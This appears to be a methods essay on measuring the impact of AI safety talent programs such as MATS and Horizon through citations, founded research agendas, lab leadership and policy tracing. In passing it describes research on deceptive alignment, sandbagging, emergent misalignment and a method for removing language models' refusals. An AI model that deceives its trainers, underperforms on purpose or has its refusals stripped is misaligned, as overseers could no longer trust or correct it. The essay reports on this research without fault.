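Dividing credit equally among authors is crude, since the person who ran the experiments gets no more than someone who commented on a draft. In machine learning, the first-named author has usually done the most work, so first-author papers are worth counting separately. Long author lists can also include alumni of several cohorts. One paper on the summer 2024 list, a review of open problems in interpretability, has 29 authors. MATS names one as a fellow of that cohort, but at least four others had taken part in earlier cohorts. If evaluators credited each cohort with the whole paper, they would count its 77 citations several times in MATS's combined total.

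Fractional counting does not remove the advantage of having a famous mentor. Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, is an author of seven of the 35 summer 2024 papers. Those seven have 627 citations, 52% of the total. Excluding the paper on refusal, his other six papers average about 40 citations, compared with 21 for the 28 papers without him.

People may read these papers because Nanda's name is on them, or he may choose better fellows and better problems. He also works on interpretability, where many researchers can cite his work. A citation count cannot separate these explanations. Comparing the fellows' papers with papers that the same mentor wrote with other junior researchers at about the same time would better test what the fellowship added.

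### The totals that MATS reports

MATS publishes program-wide totals in its calls for applications and on its website. They have grown quickly:

| Where the claim appears | Papers | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, call closing in October 2025 | 115+ | 5,200+ | 32 |
| MATS, call closing in January 2026 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 |
| MATS, call for autumn 2026 | 200+ | 12,300+ | – |
| MATS, website in September 2026 | 220+ | 19,000+ | 59 |

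Some other websites list more than 160 papers, more than 8,000 citations and an h-index of 40. These figures fall between those in the January and autumn calls, so they probably come from an older MATS claim rather than an independent count.

The September figures are the ones to quote, with their date, but the growth they show needs explaining. In about a year, the number of papers nearly doubled and the number of citations more than tripled. Even more surprising, the h-index rose from 37 to 59 in eight or nine months. An index of 37 means that at most 37 papers had 38 or more citations, so at least 22 of the papers that now have 59 or more must have had 37 or fewer at the time, or not been on the list. This may be real growth, since the field is growing so fast, but MATS may also have switched databases or widened its list. MATS counted arXiv papers in its 2025 call but "research publications"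 on its website, and it does not give a counting method beside any of these totals.

Dividing 19,000 citations by the 631 participants gives about 30 each, which is a poor estimate of what a typical fellow achieves. Many fellows finished too recently to have collected citations, and the total includes credit that belongs to mentors and other co-authors. If fractional counting reduced the total in the same proportion as it reduces the 2022–23 list, about 6,000 citations would remain. That ratio comes from only eight papers, so the true figure could be quite different, but it would almost certainly be well below 19,000.

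### What citation databases leave out

Many AI safety researchers publish informally. When MATS surveyed 72 alumni in 2024, 68% had published something, and the most common type of publication, at 45%, was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where researchers often share early results. MATS's profile of Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organization Apollo Research, mentions his LessWrong posts and no papers from his time in the program. Databases cover these posts unevenly and do not count the links that researchers often use to cite each other.

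Citation counts may understate the influence of "SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)", which Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins posted on LessWrong in February 2023. They had found strings of text that made GPT models behave bizarrely. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 18 citations for the post, compared with 144 for a paper from the same cohort about how small neural networks learn mathematical operations. Yet MATS also lists the study of such strings, now called glitch tokens, among the research agendas its fellows helped develop. That claim may or may not be accurate, but an evaluator who saw only the 18 citations would have little reason to check it.

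Labs also publish important work on their own websites. In May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on the company's interpretability site. They extracted millions of features, many understandable to people, from one of Anthropic's commercial models. Researchers, including two MATS fellows on the summer 2024 list, cite this work, but a search limited to preprint servers and conference proceedings would not find it. Google Scholar is better at finding web pages, though it sometimes splits one work across several records. An evaluator should therefore search for known works by title and combine the results.

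Some work leaves no public record. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, another MATS alum, was a contractor for METR, which measures what AI models can do, and evaluated GPT-4 before its release. Someone who persuades colleagues at a lab to change how they monitor a model may never be allowed to write about it. A policy memo may stay inside the office that commissioned it, although some government documents have reference lists that an evaluator can search separately.

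Because of these gaps, citation counts understate the influence of policy fellowships and of programs whose alumni join labs. An evaluator can partly correct for this by asking each person for up to five pieces of work of any kind and searching for evidence that others used them. It is best to list the results beside the citation total rather than add them to it, because a link in a forum post takes much less effort than a reference in a reviewed paper.

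### Agreement with expert judgment

If citations are a good measure of research quality, papers that experts rate highly should usually collect more of them. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, tested this with data from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. As its program chairs in 2014, they sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee accepted only about half the papers the other accepted. If they had chosen at random, the overlap would have been about a quarter.

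Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citation counts of all 414 accepted papers and of the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They correlated the logarithm of each count with the reviewers' scores, using logarithms so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Reviewers' score | Papers | Correlation with citations |
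|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accepted | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Likely impact | Accepted | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence | Accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality | Rejected | 0.22 |

The near-zero correlation for accepted papers understates reviewers' ability, because they had already removed most of the papers they thought weak, and the rest are harder to rank. The correlation was higher for rejected papers, at 0.22, but that explains only about 5% of the variation in citations. One rejected paper now has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence. Cortes and Lawrence suspect this is because clear papers are both easier to judge and more likely to be cited.

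The results cast at least as much doubt on reviewers' scores as on citations. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of only 0.55, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half of the variation in a typical reviewer's scores was personal opinion. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) discusses this experiment alongside work by Goldberg and colleagues, who found similar inconsistency and bias when people reviewed the reviews. So when a paper has many citations but a low score from experts, an evaluator should not assume the experts are right.

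Cortes and Lawrence also warn against judging individual researchers by how many papers they have at top conferences, especially early in their careers. Most people in talent programs are at that stage. Whether a fellow's only submission is accepted may depend on which committee reviewed it, so the share of a small cohort with accepted papers will vary a good deal by chance.

For the 2014 Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment, panels of academics graded work from universities across the UK. *The Metric Tide* (2015), a review that James Wilsdon led for England's university funding council, compared the grades of 149,670 individual outputs with 15 metrics, including citation counts. It concluded that the metrics gave significantly different results from the panels and could not replace them.

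Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman later argued that this analysis set too high a standard for the metrics, because the assessment was meant to judge institutions, not single papers. When they compared whole institutions in 2019, they found fairly good agreement in physics, clinical medicine and public health. Errors about individual papers partly cancel out in a large group, which is some reassurance when comparing two programs with hundreds of papers each. It is much less reassuring for a cohort like the invented one above, where one person has 92% of the citations and little else can cancel an error about that person.

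An evaluator can learn more about influence by reading some of the papers that cite a work. Suppose an evaluator read a random sample of 20 of the 671 papers citing the Llama 2 steering paper and found that four used or built on its method. The best estimate would be that 134 of the 671 did so, but with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from about 40 to 290. One real example is a summer 2024 paper in which two MATS fellows and a mentor developed a steering method and compared it with Panickssery's. This is good evidence of influence, but it comes from inside the program, so an evaluator interested in the wider field should count such cases separately.

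Reading the citing papers also helps evaluators judge whether the influence was good. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction," a paper from summer 2024, showed how to stop a language model from refusing harmful requests. Its 389 citations could come from people trying to strengthen refusal as a safeguard or trying to remove it.

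## Identifying who founded a research agenda or organization

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins's glitch-token post has only 18 citations, but it may have helped start a line of research. Arb Research, a small consultancy, compiles an annual list of work in the field. Its *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* includes an entry called "model psychopathology", which covers the search for strange phenomena in language models and gives glitch tokens as one of two examples. An evaluator who counts founders would give some credit to Rumbelow and Watkins, and perhaps to MATS.

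Founders are harder to count than citations because someone has to judge what counts as an agenda, who had the idea for it and when work on it began. Two evaluators will give similar answers only if they follow the same written steps.

### A coding procedure

Backward tracing suits this measure, since there are far fewer agendas than participants. The person doing the tracing, called a coder, can work as follows:

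1. Choose a list of agendas that no talent program compiled, and fix it before looking up anyone's career.
2. For each agenda, find the first public statement, which is the earliest paper or post that sets out both the problem and a way to work on it.
3. Name the originators, who are normally the authors of that statement, and note anyone they credit with the idea.
4. Check that other people took it up. A reasonable minimum is three papers or posts from at least two groups that include none of the originators.
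5. Record every program that each originator attended before the statement appeared, and whether they went as a participant, a mentor or a member of staff.
6. Have another coder repeat steps 2 to 5 without seeing these answers, and report how often the two agree before they discuss their differences.

The 2025 *Shallow review* is a good starting list because its compilers were trying to map research, not rate programs. Coefficient Giving, which also funds MATS and BlueDot, paid for it, but it is hard to see how that would favor either program. The review covers about 70 agendas and 800 links from the year to November 2025. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in almost any of it. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, reported that a language model seemed to have invented the titles of all three works listed there, though the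 links were right. A coder should therefore open every link.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* uses "agenda" loosely. Its methodology section says that similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" can make something an agenda. The review describes one entry, on adjusting models by repeatedly correcting their output, as "leaderless". Coders need to be able to answer "no identifiable founder", or they will invent a founder.

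Evaluators also should not treat everyone named in an agenda's entry as a founder. The *Pragmatic interpretability* entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists ten people, including Neel Nanda, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers. All ten have some connection to the work, but it would be odd to call them all founders.

The compilers divided the agendas among themselves, so they have no agreement figure that an evaluator could use. Suppose two coders judge whether each of 40 agendas had a founder who had attended a talent program. They both answer yes for 8 and no for 24, and each answers yes alone for another 4. They agree on 32 of 40, or 80%, but because each answers yes 30% of the time, they would agree on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.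 The coders agree on only half of the 16 agendas that at least one of them credits to a program alumnus. A funder should see this last figure, because a program can get credit only from those 16 agendas.

### An older case: learned optimization

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an internal objective. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer. Its objective can match the training objective throughout training but differ from it in other situations. In their example, an agent is trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may head for a red object, because reaching doors and reaching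 red things earned the same reward in training. They called the problem of making the two objectives match "inner alignment".

The first step of the procedure is difficult here because the 2025 list has no entry for mesa-optimization, learned optimization or inner alignment. It has entries on testing models for deception and for scheming, which are close to a worry that Hubinger and colleagues discussed at length, but a coder using only the list would never find their paper. The compilers warn that their categories are specific to the year. An evaluator judging programs from the 2010s should therefore combine several years' lists, including at least one from soon after the cohorts finished.

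It is harder to establish who had an idea first. Hubinger and colleagues say they coined the term "mesa-optimization", but they don't present the concern behind it as new. In a footnote, they say that earlier work often used the idea of "optimization daemons", a framework that they consider potentially misleading and "hope to supplant". They also describe the problem as one kind of "reward-result gap", a term from a paper by Jan Leike and colleagues. They took "mesa" from someone who had proposed it as the opposite of "meta".

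Coders could name as founders either the people who first raised the worry, in discussions of "daemons", or the five people who wrote the 2019 paper that made it something others could work on. The second choice fits the definition of a research agenda better, because "Risks from Learned Optimization" has precise definitions, two main research questions and a long discussion of the conditions under which mesa-optimizers might appear. But the coders should agree on this rule beforehand and record the earlier discussions as a precursor, since otherwise the credit goes to whoever chose the name that people kept using.

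Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, said in the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* that he had gone to the MIRI Summer Fellows program, where people were already discussing optimization daemons, and wrote the paper with others who were there. This is unusually direct evidence of a program's influence, because he met both the idea and at least some of his co-authors through it. MIRI's other roles make it harder to decide how much credit the program deserves, since Hubinger was already an intern there, MIRI supported the research, and one of the five authors, Scott Garrabrant, was on its research staff. If MIRI had run no summer program that year, Hubinger might still have heard about daemons through his internship.

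The more common the idea already was at MIRI, the less original the authors were, but the more the program contributed by passing it on to people who developed it. Passing on ideas is part of the program's job, so a coder who credits only originality would underrate it.

### Two recent cases

Emergent misalignment is easier to date. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and six co-authors published a paper with that title in early 2025. They had trained language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The *Shallow review* calls this a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work" and lists 17 outputs.

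Coders could still disagree about whether a surprising result is an agenda. The paper contained a finding and a way to reproduce it, and other people turned these into a line of research. A June 2025 study of the effect by OpenAI researchers is better evidence that others took it up than the number of outputs, because the original authors may have worked on some of those outputs.

"Emergent Misalignment" started a research agenda, but it is less clear who should be named as the founder. Betley is the first author. Evans is the last author and leads research at Truthful AI, a nonprofit. If a coder names only Evans, credit goes only to programs he attended many years ago, if there were any. If a coder names all eight authors, a fellowship that one of the junior authors attended the year before would get credit for an eighth of the agenda, or for all of it if the rule gives full credit for each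 author. The best evidence is the authors' own statements about who proposed the experiment and who ran it. If there are none, the coder can ask them.

The same problem arises between a mentor and a fellow in work on testing AI models for deception. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues devoted a section of a paper to deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues its training objective only as a means to some other goal. Early in 2023, Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS with Hubinger as his mentor. He concluded that deceptive alignment was the biggest problem and that no one was building tests for it. That May, he and his colleagues launched Apollo Research with a plan to break deception into measurable parts and test for each.

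A coder could treat this work as Hubinger's idea, carried out by a fellow, or as a new agenda. Looking for the source of the problem would lead the coder to credit Hubinger, and therefore the MIRI program, while looking for the source of the method would credit Hobbhahn and his colleagues, and therefore MATS. Both answers are defensible, but each gives all the credit to a different program. Splitting it equally between problem and method is probably fairest here, but would be a poor rule for Jesse Hoogland, another fellow whom Hubinger mentored at MATS. Hoogland became interested in how models develop during training and helped start an agenda on that, which was not Hubinger's subject.

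| | Learned optimization | Emergent misalignment | Tests for deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 2025 list? | No | Yes, 17 outputs | Yes, 13 outputs |
| First public statement | The 2019 paper, or earlier discussions of daemons | The 2025 paper | Apollo's 2023 launch, or the 2019 paper |
| Originators | Five authors, or those who discussed daemons | Evans, Betley or all eight authors | Hobbhahn and colleagues, or Hubinger and co-authors |
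| Program to credit | MIRI Summer Fellows, at least for Hubinger | Depends on which authors count | MATS, or MIRI Summer Fellows |
| Main disagreement | Naming or inventing | Senior or junior authors | Mentor or fellow |

### Founding an organization

An evaluator should count organizations separately from agendas. Apollo began with interpretability research and tests of model behavior. ARC Evals, now called METR, was already testing models for dangerous abilities when Apollo began. Apollo's founders wrote that a separate evaluation team would be worth having even if it did nothing different. On that view, someone can found a valuable organization without starting a new agenda.

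An organization's founders and founding date are usually easier to establish than its causes. Apollo is one of MATS's best-known successes. In Asya's essay *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Hobbhahn says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He explains that MATS gave him time to develop an agenda and run experiments, and that he found "great starting members" there. In a MATS advertisement, he uses the slightly weaker "almost certainly" instead of "definitely".

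Hobbhahn had several earlier influences. According to a summary in the essay, which Asya produced with the language model Claude and lightly edited, someone gave him Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he later took a master's degree and began a PhD in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. He took part in AI Safety Camp in 2021–22. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, as mariushobbhahn, that the camp had influenced his decision to go deeper into the field, though less than MATS did. He also lists a part-time research post at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, from June 2022 to April 2023.

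In July 2022, Hobbhahn also won a $30,103 grant for nine months of independent research alongside his PhD. In AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, the grantmakers note that he already had a good record of publishing AI safety research online, and they list the founding of Apollo among the grant's outcomes. Hobbhahn calls his personal grants "super important" because they removed his worries about money and a stable career. If the nine months began when he won the grant, they ran until about the end of March 2023 and overlapped with MATS, which makes the grant's influence even harder to separate from that of MATS. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records a recommendation of $1,535,480 for Apollo's start-up costs, made a month after its launch.

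The evidence supports a fairly strong claim that MATS changed when and how Apollo began. The order of events fits, and the founder, Hobbhahn, describes a believable mechanism and has no obvious reason to understate his own part. But the evidence does not support giving MATS full credit for Apollo, because Hobbhahn also credits the grants, the donors and people in the San Francisco Bay Area who encouraged him to try. If the camp, the personal grant, MATS and the start-up grant were all necessary, the counterfactual rule would credit each with a whole organization, for a total of four. An equal split would credit each with a quarter of Apollo.

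His statement also doesn't show that no similar organization would have appeared. He may be right that there would have been no Apollo, but someone else might have started testing models for deception six months later. Both versions of the quotation come from people with an interest in the answer. MATS was recruiting, and Asya, whose team funds MATS, says she chose the testimonials partly to make her case. An evaluator could check his account by asking Apollo's other early members what they would have done in 2023 without MATS. Apollo started with eight members, many of whom had worked together before.

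Hobbhahn guesses that AI Safety Camp is about 50 times cheaper than MATS, though he says he did no research on this. If he is right, the camp would have been as good a use of money in his case even if it deserved only a fiftieth as much credit for Apollo as MATS did.

MATS's overall founder figures are even less clear than the Apollo case. In its call that closed in October 2025, MATS claimed that 10% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 had co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that were still active. Its next call gave the figure as "around 10%" of alumni and didn't require the start-ups to be active. In an appeal for funds, Kidd wrote that 10% of alumni had founded "AI safety orgs or teams", which could include a new team inside a large company. These percentages also count people, not organizations. If 10% of all 446 fellows at the time of the later call were founders, that would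 be about 45 people, but only 15 organizations if each had three co-founders from MATS.

### Strengths and weaknesses

Counting founders can capture original work that citation counts miss, such as a forum post or the launch of an organization. It also gives some weight to people who create jobs for others. *AI safety undervalues founders*, written by a leader of MATS, argues that the field gives researchers and prolific writers too much status compared with people who build organizations. The writer admits to a conflict of interest, but the point about measurement is sound, because someone who starts a research group and hires 20 people may publish nothing for two years.

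The biggest weakness is that foundings are rare. If half of the 70 or so agendas on the 2025 list have an identifiable founder and a third of those founders attended a talent program, there would be about 12 foundings to divide among all the programs since the mid-2010s. A single disputed case could then change the ranking. The count also depends on how the compilers divide the field. They list tests of deception, scheming and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) as separate agendas. A program whose alumni started all three would be credited with three agendas this year and perhaps one next year, since Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety reports that its compilers often split and merge entries.

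Hindsight makes the record tidier than the events were, because coders know which agendas succeeded and founders remember the conversations that turned out to matter. The compilers' "graveyard" of inactive agendas helps, but many ideas are abandoned before anyone lists them. If the failures go unlisted, a program whose alumni tried ten agendas and succeeded with one will look the same as a program whose alumni tried only one and succeeded.

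Counting founders also rewards branding. A researcher who gives an old problem a memorable name may get an entry, while someone who quietly solves part of it will not. Most of the work comes later and gets no credit on this measure. The 2025 list has 44 outputs under sparse coding, a way of breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts. The people who made the method work on large models would get no credit unless they also wrote the first statement. Apollo's starting team included a lead engineer and a chief operating officer, whom a coder would also miss by counting only the chief executive. Listing early contributors in a separate column would partly fix this, though coders will probably disagree about them even more than about founders.

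### When a popular agenda may not have helped

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, is among the most popular agendas in the field, and many talent programs have trained people to do it. The 2025 list has 33 outputs under reverse engineering and 44 under sparse coding, compared with 22 under control, the study of how to get useful work safely from models that may be trying to resist.

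Some safety researchers think mechanistic interpretability was probably bad for the field overall. Their main argument is that hundreds of capable people spent years on it when they could have done something more useful. They also think its ambition made the research worse, because people claimed more progress toward understanding whole models than they had made. They wish researchers had used simpler tools on concrete problems from the start.

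Defenders of interpretability research think it is worth pursuing for its long-term value. When Apollo launched, its founders called current interpretability research "strongly net positive for safety in expectation", although they accepted that it might eventually help make models more capable and that its tools were not ready for the most advanced models. They thought that an audit of a model should eventually examine its internal reasoning as well as its behavior, since a capable enough model could fool any test of behavior alone. They had an interest in this view because they were about to start an interpretability team. The MATS leader who wrote about founders also includes mechanistic interpretability among the agendas in which many more people could do useful work.

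Defenders and critics can both cite the newer pragmatic approach. Its researchers apply light tools, such as steering a model or probing its activations, to specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. Defenders can point out that many of these tools came from interpretability researchers. Critics can reply that the field could have had them sooner and with fewer people. Counting papers or founders can't settle the disagreement, which is mostly about what those people would otherwise have done.

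A similar dispute about organizations arose in the discussion of the MATS leader's essay. One commenter objected that the central examples of founders in AI safety are the people who started Anthropic and OpenAI. The author replied with a list of nonprofits and smaller companies, including Apollo, METR and MATS itself. The same commenter feared that encouraging young people to found something would mostly produce companies that sell training environments to the big labs. The author knew of two such companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote it. Evaluators who accept the commenter's examples would count founders with far more influence, but many of their readers would want to count that influence as negative.

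## Tracing leadership at AI labs and effects on policy

Few alumni of talent programs will found a lab or start a research agenda. Many more take posts at existing labs or in government, where they may be able to change how a company tests a model or what a law requires. An evaluator can look up most of these posts in a day or two, but finding out whether the alumni changed any decisions takes far longer.

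### Coding seniority at a lab

Job titles alone are a poor guide to seniority because labs use them differently. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous model capabilities, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. A coder who searched only for heads of safety would miss that officer. It is better to sort people by what they control:

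| Level | What the person controls | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Team lead | The work of one safety team | A lab document, or two colleagues, naming them as lead |
| Head of safety | Several safety teams, or one safety function for the whole company | An announcement of who reports to them |
| Executive | Money, computing power or releases beyond the safety teams | A written policy giving them that power, or a record of their using it |

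For each post, the coder also records the start and end dates, the size of the team on both dates, and the person's decision rights. The main rights are over hiring, computing power, research priorities and model releases. The coder can mark each one "decides", "advises", "no say" or "unknown". An outsider will have to mark most of them "unknown", which is better than guessing from the person's job title.

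The dates when alumni held each post matter because a count of current posts can be very misleading. Suppose one alum of Program A ran safety at a lab for three years and left last month, while three alumni of Program B became team leads last month. Program B leads three to zero on current posts, but Program A leads by three years to three months on total time in post. Time in post is the better measure, though a head of safety who did little for six years would still score higher than one who stopped a dangerous release after six months.

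Labs also create more leadership posts as they grow. Suppose a lab had four safety leads in 2022, one of them from a given program, and has 20 in 2026, three of them from that program. The program's number of leaders has tripled, but its share has fallen from 25% to 15%. Program staff will naturally report the tripling, so an evaluator should report both figures.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

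OpenAI's Superalignment team shows that a person can hold a senior title at a lab without having much control. The company set up the team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder, led it with Jan Leike. According to Quartz, OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of its computing power to the work over four years. When Leike left in May 2024, he described himself as "head of alignment, superalignment lead, and executive", as quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

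Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never fulfilled its promise to give Leike's team a fifth of its computing power. A coder working from those titles would put Leike at the top level and might wrongly assume that he controlled that share. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and five people familiar with its work supported his account. They said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. The leaders' decision rights shrank while their titles stayed the same, so a coder needs to record when they held those rights separately from when they held the post.

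OpenAI disbanded the team after about ten months and moved its work to other groups. An evaluator who counted lab leaders every January would find the team only in 2024. In a second article that August, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left OpenAI, including John Schulman, another cofounder, and the researchers Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu.

Those three had helped write the team's best-known paper, on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, and researchers elsewhere have followed it up. The team therefore had some influence on research despite lacking the resources its leaders expected. Leaving a lab doesn't necessarily end a person's influence. Leike went on to lead similar work at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, has probably had more effect on public debate about AI since then than he had on the company while he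 worked there. The coder should close the record for the post when someone leaves but keep following the person.

### Safety leadership at OpenAI in late 2026

OpenAI has reorganized its safety work again since then. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told staff in early July 2026 that he was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), summarizing reporting by Wired, describes the new structure. Mia Glaese, already vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and all the safety teams now report to her. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. By the end of September, Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) gave Jain's title without "interim".

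| Person | Post at OpenAI | Dates | Level | Control of releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Co-lead of Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Head of safety | Unknown |
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems | Until 2024 | Head of safety | Unknown |
| Heidecke | Head of safety systems | 2024 to July 2026 | Head of safety | Unknown |
| Jain | Head of safety systems, at first interim | From July 2026 | Head of safety | Unknown |
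| Glaese | Vice president of research and safety | From July 2026 | Executive, provisionally | Unknown |

Even this short table required some guesses. Leike called himself an executive, but the evidence about computing power supports only the middle level. Glaese's title covers research as well as safety, which suggests power beyond the safety teams but doesn't prove it. OpenAI also has a Head of Preparedness, hired earlier in 2026 to deal with severe risks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. A coder could count one head of safety or two, depending on how they define a company-wide function.

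People disagree about whether the July change strengthened safety staff. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it would give them an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described it as part of a long series of safety exits and disbanded teams. One worry about such a merger is that a manager responsible for both research and safety has less reason to delay a release. A better test than job titles would be whether safety staff delayed or changed a larger share of launches after July than before.

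The departures also make it harder to compare labs. Chang (2026) noted that month in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI staff had already moved to Anthropic. Counting people rather than posts ever held avoids counting someone twice if they have led a team at both companies.

### How to trace a decision

Process tracing is a method from political science for finding out what caused a single event. It suits both lab and policy decisions. The evaluator works through five steps:

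1. Name the decision narrowly enough that it could have gone otherwise. "California required large developers to publish safety frameworks" is usable, while "California took AI safety seriously" is not.
2. List the rival explanations, including one in which the alum made no difference.
3. Before looking, write down what evidence each explanation would lead one to expect.
4. Look for documents and testimony that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.
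5. Grade the confidence in each link of the chain, from the program to the person and from the person to the decision.

The fourth step is the hardest because most of the readily available evidence fits every explanation. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist, sorted evidence by how much it can prove. A claim must pass a hoop test to survive. For example, the alum must have been involved before the decision changed, but passing this test proves little. A smoking gun, such as a dated memo whose wording later appears in a law, strongly supports the claim, but its absence doesn't rule the claim out. Van Evera called weaker evidence, such as a press release, a straw in the wind.

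Rough probabilities show how much these differences matter. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% chance that an advocacy group changed what a bill required. The evaluator might find a press release from the group praising the bill 90% of the time if the group changed the requirements and 60% of the time if it didn't. Finding one raises the probability from 30% to only 39%. A dated draft from the group, with wording that entered the bill a week later, might turn up 40% of the time if the group changed the requirements and 2% of the time if it didn't. Finding that draft raises the probability from 30% to about 90%.

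If the evaluator searches for the draft and doesn't find it, the estimate should fall from 30% to about 21%, but only if the search could have found it. When a legislature keeps such letters secret, an empty search isn't evidence, and the estimate stays at 30%.

Four grades are probably enough for the last step. A link is "documented" if a record establishes it directly, "probable" if the evidence fits it much better than the main rival explanations, "possible" if the evidence fits those explanations about as well, and "not shown" if nobody has produced evidence for it.

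### A Horizon fellow and California's SB 53

Thomas Woodside, a former fellow of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, is a useful test case because official records confirm part of his career history. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, states in its biography of him that he worked on research grants there as a Horizon Junior Fellow. He later co-founded the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. Encode, another advocacy group, quotes him in a press release supporting SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI.

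The decision to be explained is the law's requirement that the largest developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This requirement applies to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's three sponsors, meaning outside groups that back a bill and often help draft it.

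At least four other explanations are plausible:

- Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, wanted the requirement anyway. SB 1047, his 2024 bill, would already have made developers write and publish a safety protocol.
- After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report favored transparency.
- The governor's office or the companies settled the terms in private.
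- The other two sponsors did the work.

The order of events is consistent with the Secure AI Project having influenced the bill, but it fits the influence of the experts' report at least as well. The Secure AI Project was already a sponsor in April 2025, when staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee described a bill that covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The claim that the project influenced the later changes therefore passes a hoop test. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener added the transparency rules in July, shortly after the experts published their final report. In his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, he also told the public that the bill enacted the experts' recommendations. This is some evidence for the report's influence, although after a veto he had an obvious reason to present the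 bill as the governor's own idea.

Testimony adds little evidence that Woodside influenced the law. In the transcript of the September 11 hearing, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener credits the expert group and discussions with the administration and others. Witnesses from Encode and Economic Security California Action gave the main testimony in support. Doug Subers spoke one sentence for the Secure AI Project, and Woodside didn't speak. This counts only slightly against him because the chair had limited each side to two witnesses. In The Intelligence Horizon's podcast episode *Thomas Woodside (Secure AI Project)*, the hosts introduce him as "a lead advocate" for the law, but hosts usually introduce guests generously.

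Letters or drafts exchanged between the sponsors and Wiener's office would be much better evidence. Reporters at the San Francisco Public Press asked for records that might show who influenced the bill. The Senate Rules Committee gave them letters sent to other committees but no direct communication with Wiener or his staff, and a spokesperson for Wiener declined to name those involved in the late changes. A public records search therefore couldn't have found the most useful documents.

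| Link | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside was a Horizon fellow | Documented | CSET's biography |
| His organization sponsored SB 53 | Documented | Committee records from April and September 2025 |
| The organization changed what the law required | Possible | It was involved early enough, but several rivals fit equally well |
| Woodside himself changed what the law required | Possible | He advocated for it, but no draft or testimony ties a provision to him |
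| The Horizon fellowship led to his part in it | Not shown | No published account of how |

The last grade matters most to anyone evaluating Horizon. Woodside's fellowship work was on research grants, not state legislation. Before the fellowship he did research at the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, so he may have entered California politics through that connection. Before changing the grade, an evaluator should ask him how he came to co-found the Secure AI Project and whom he met through Horizon, since one interview could settle much of this.

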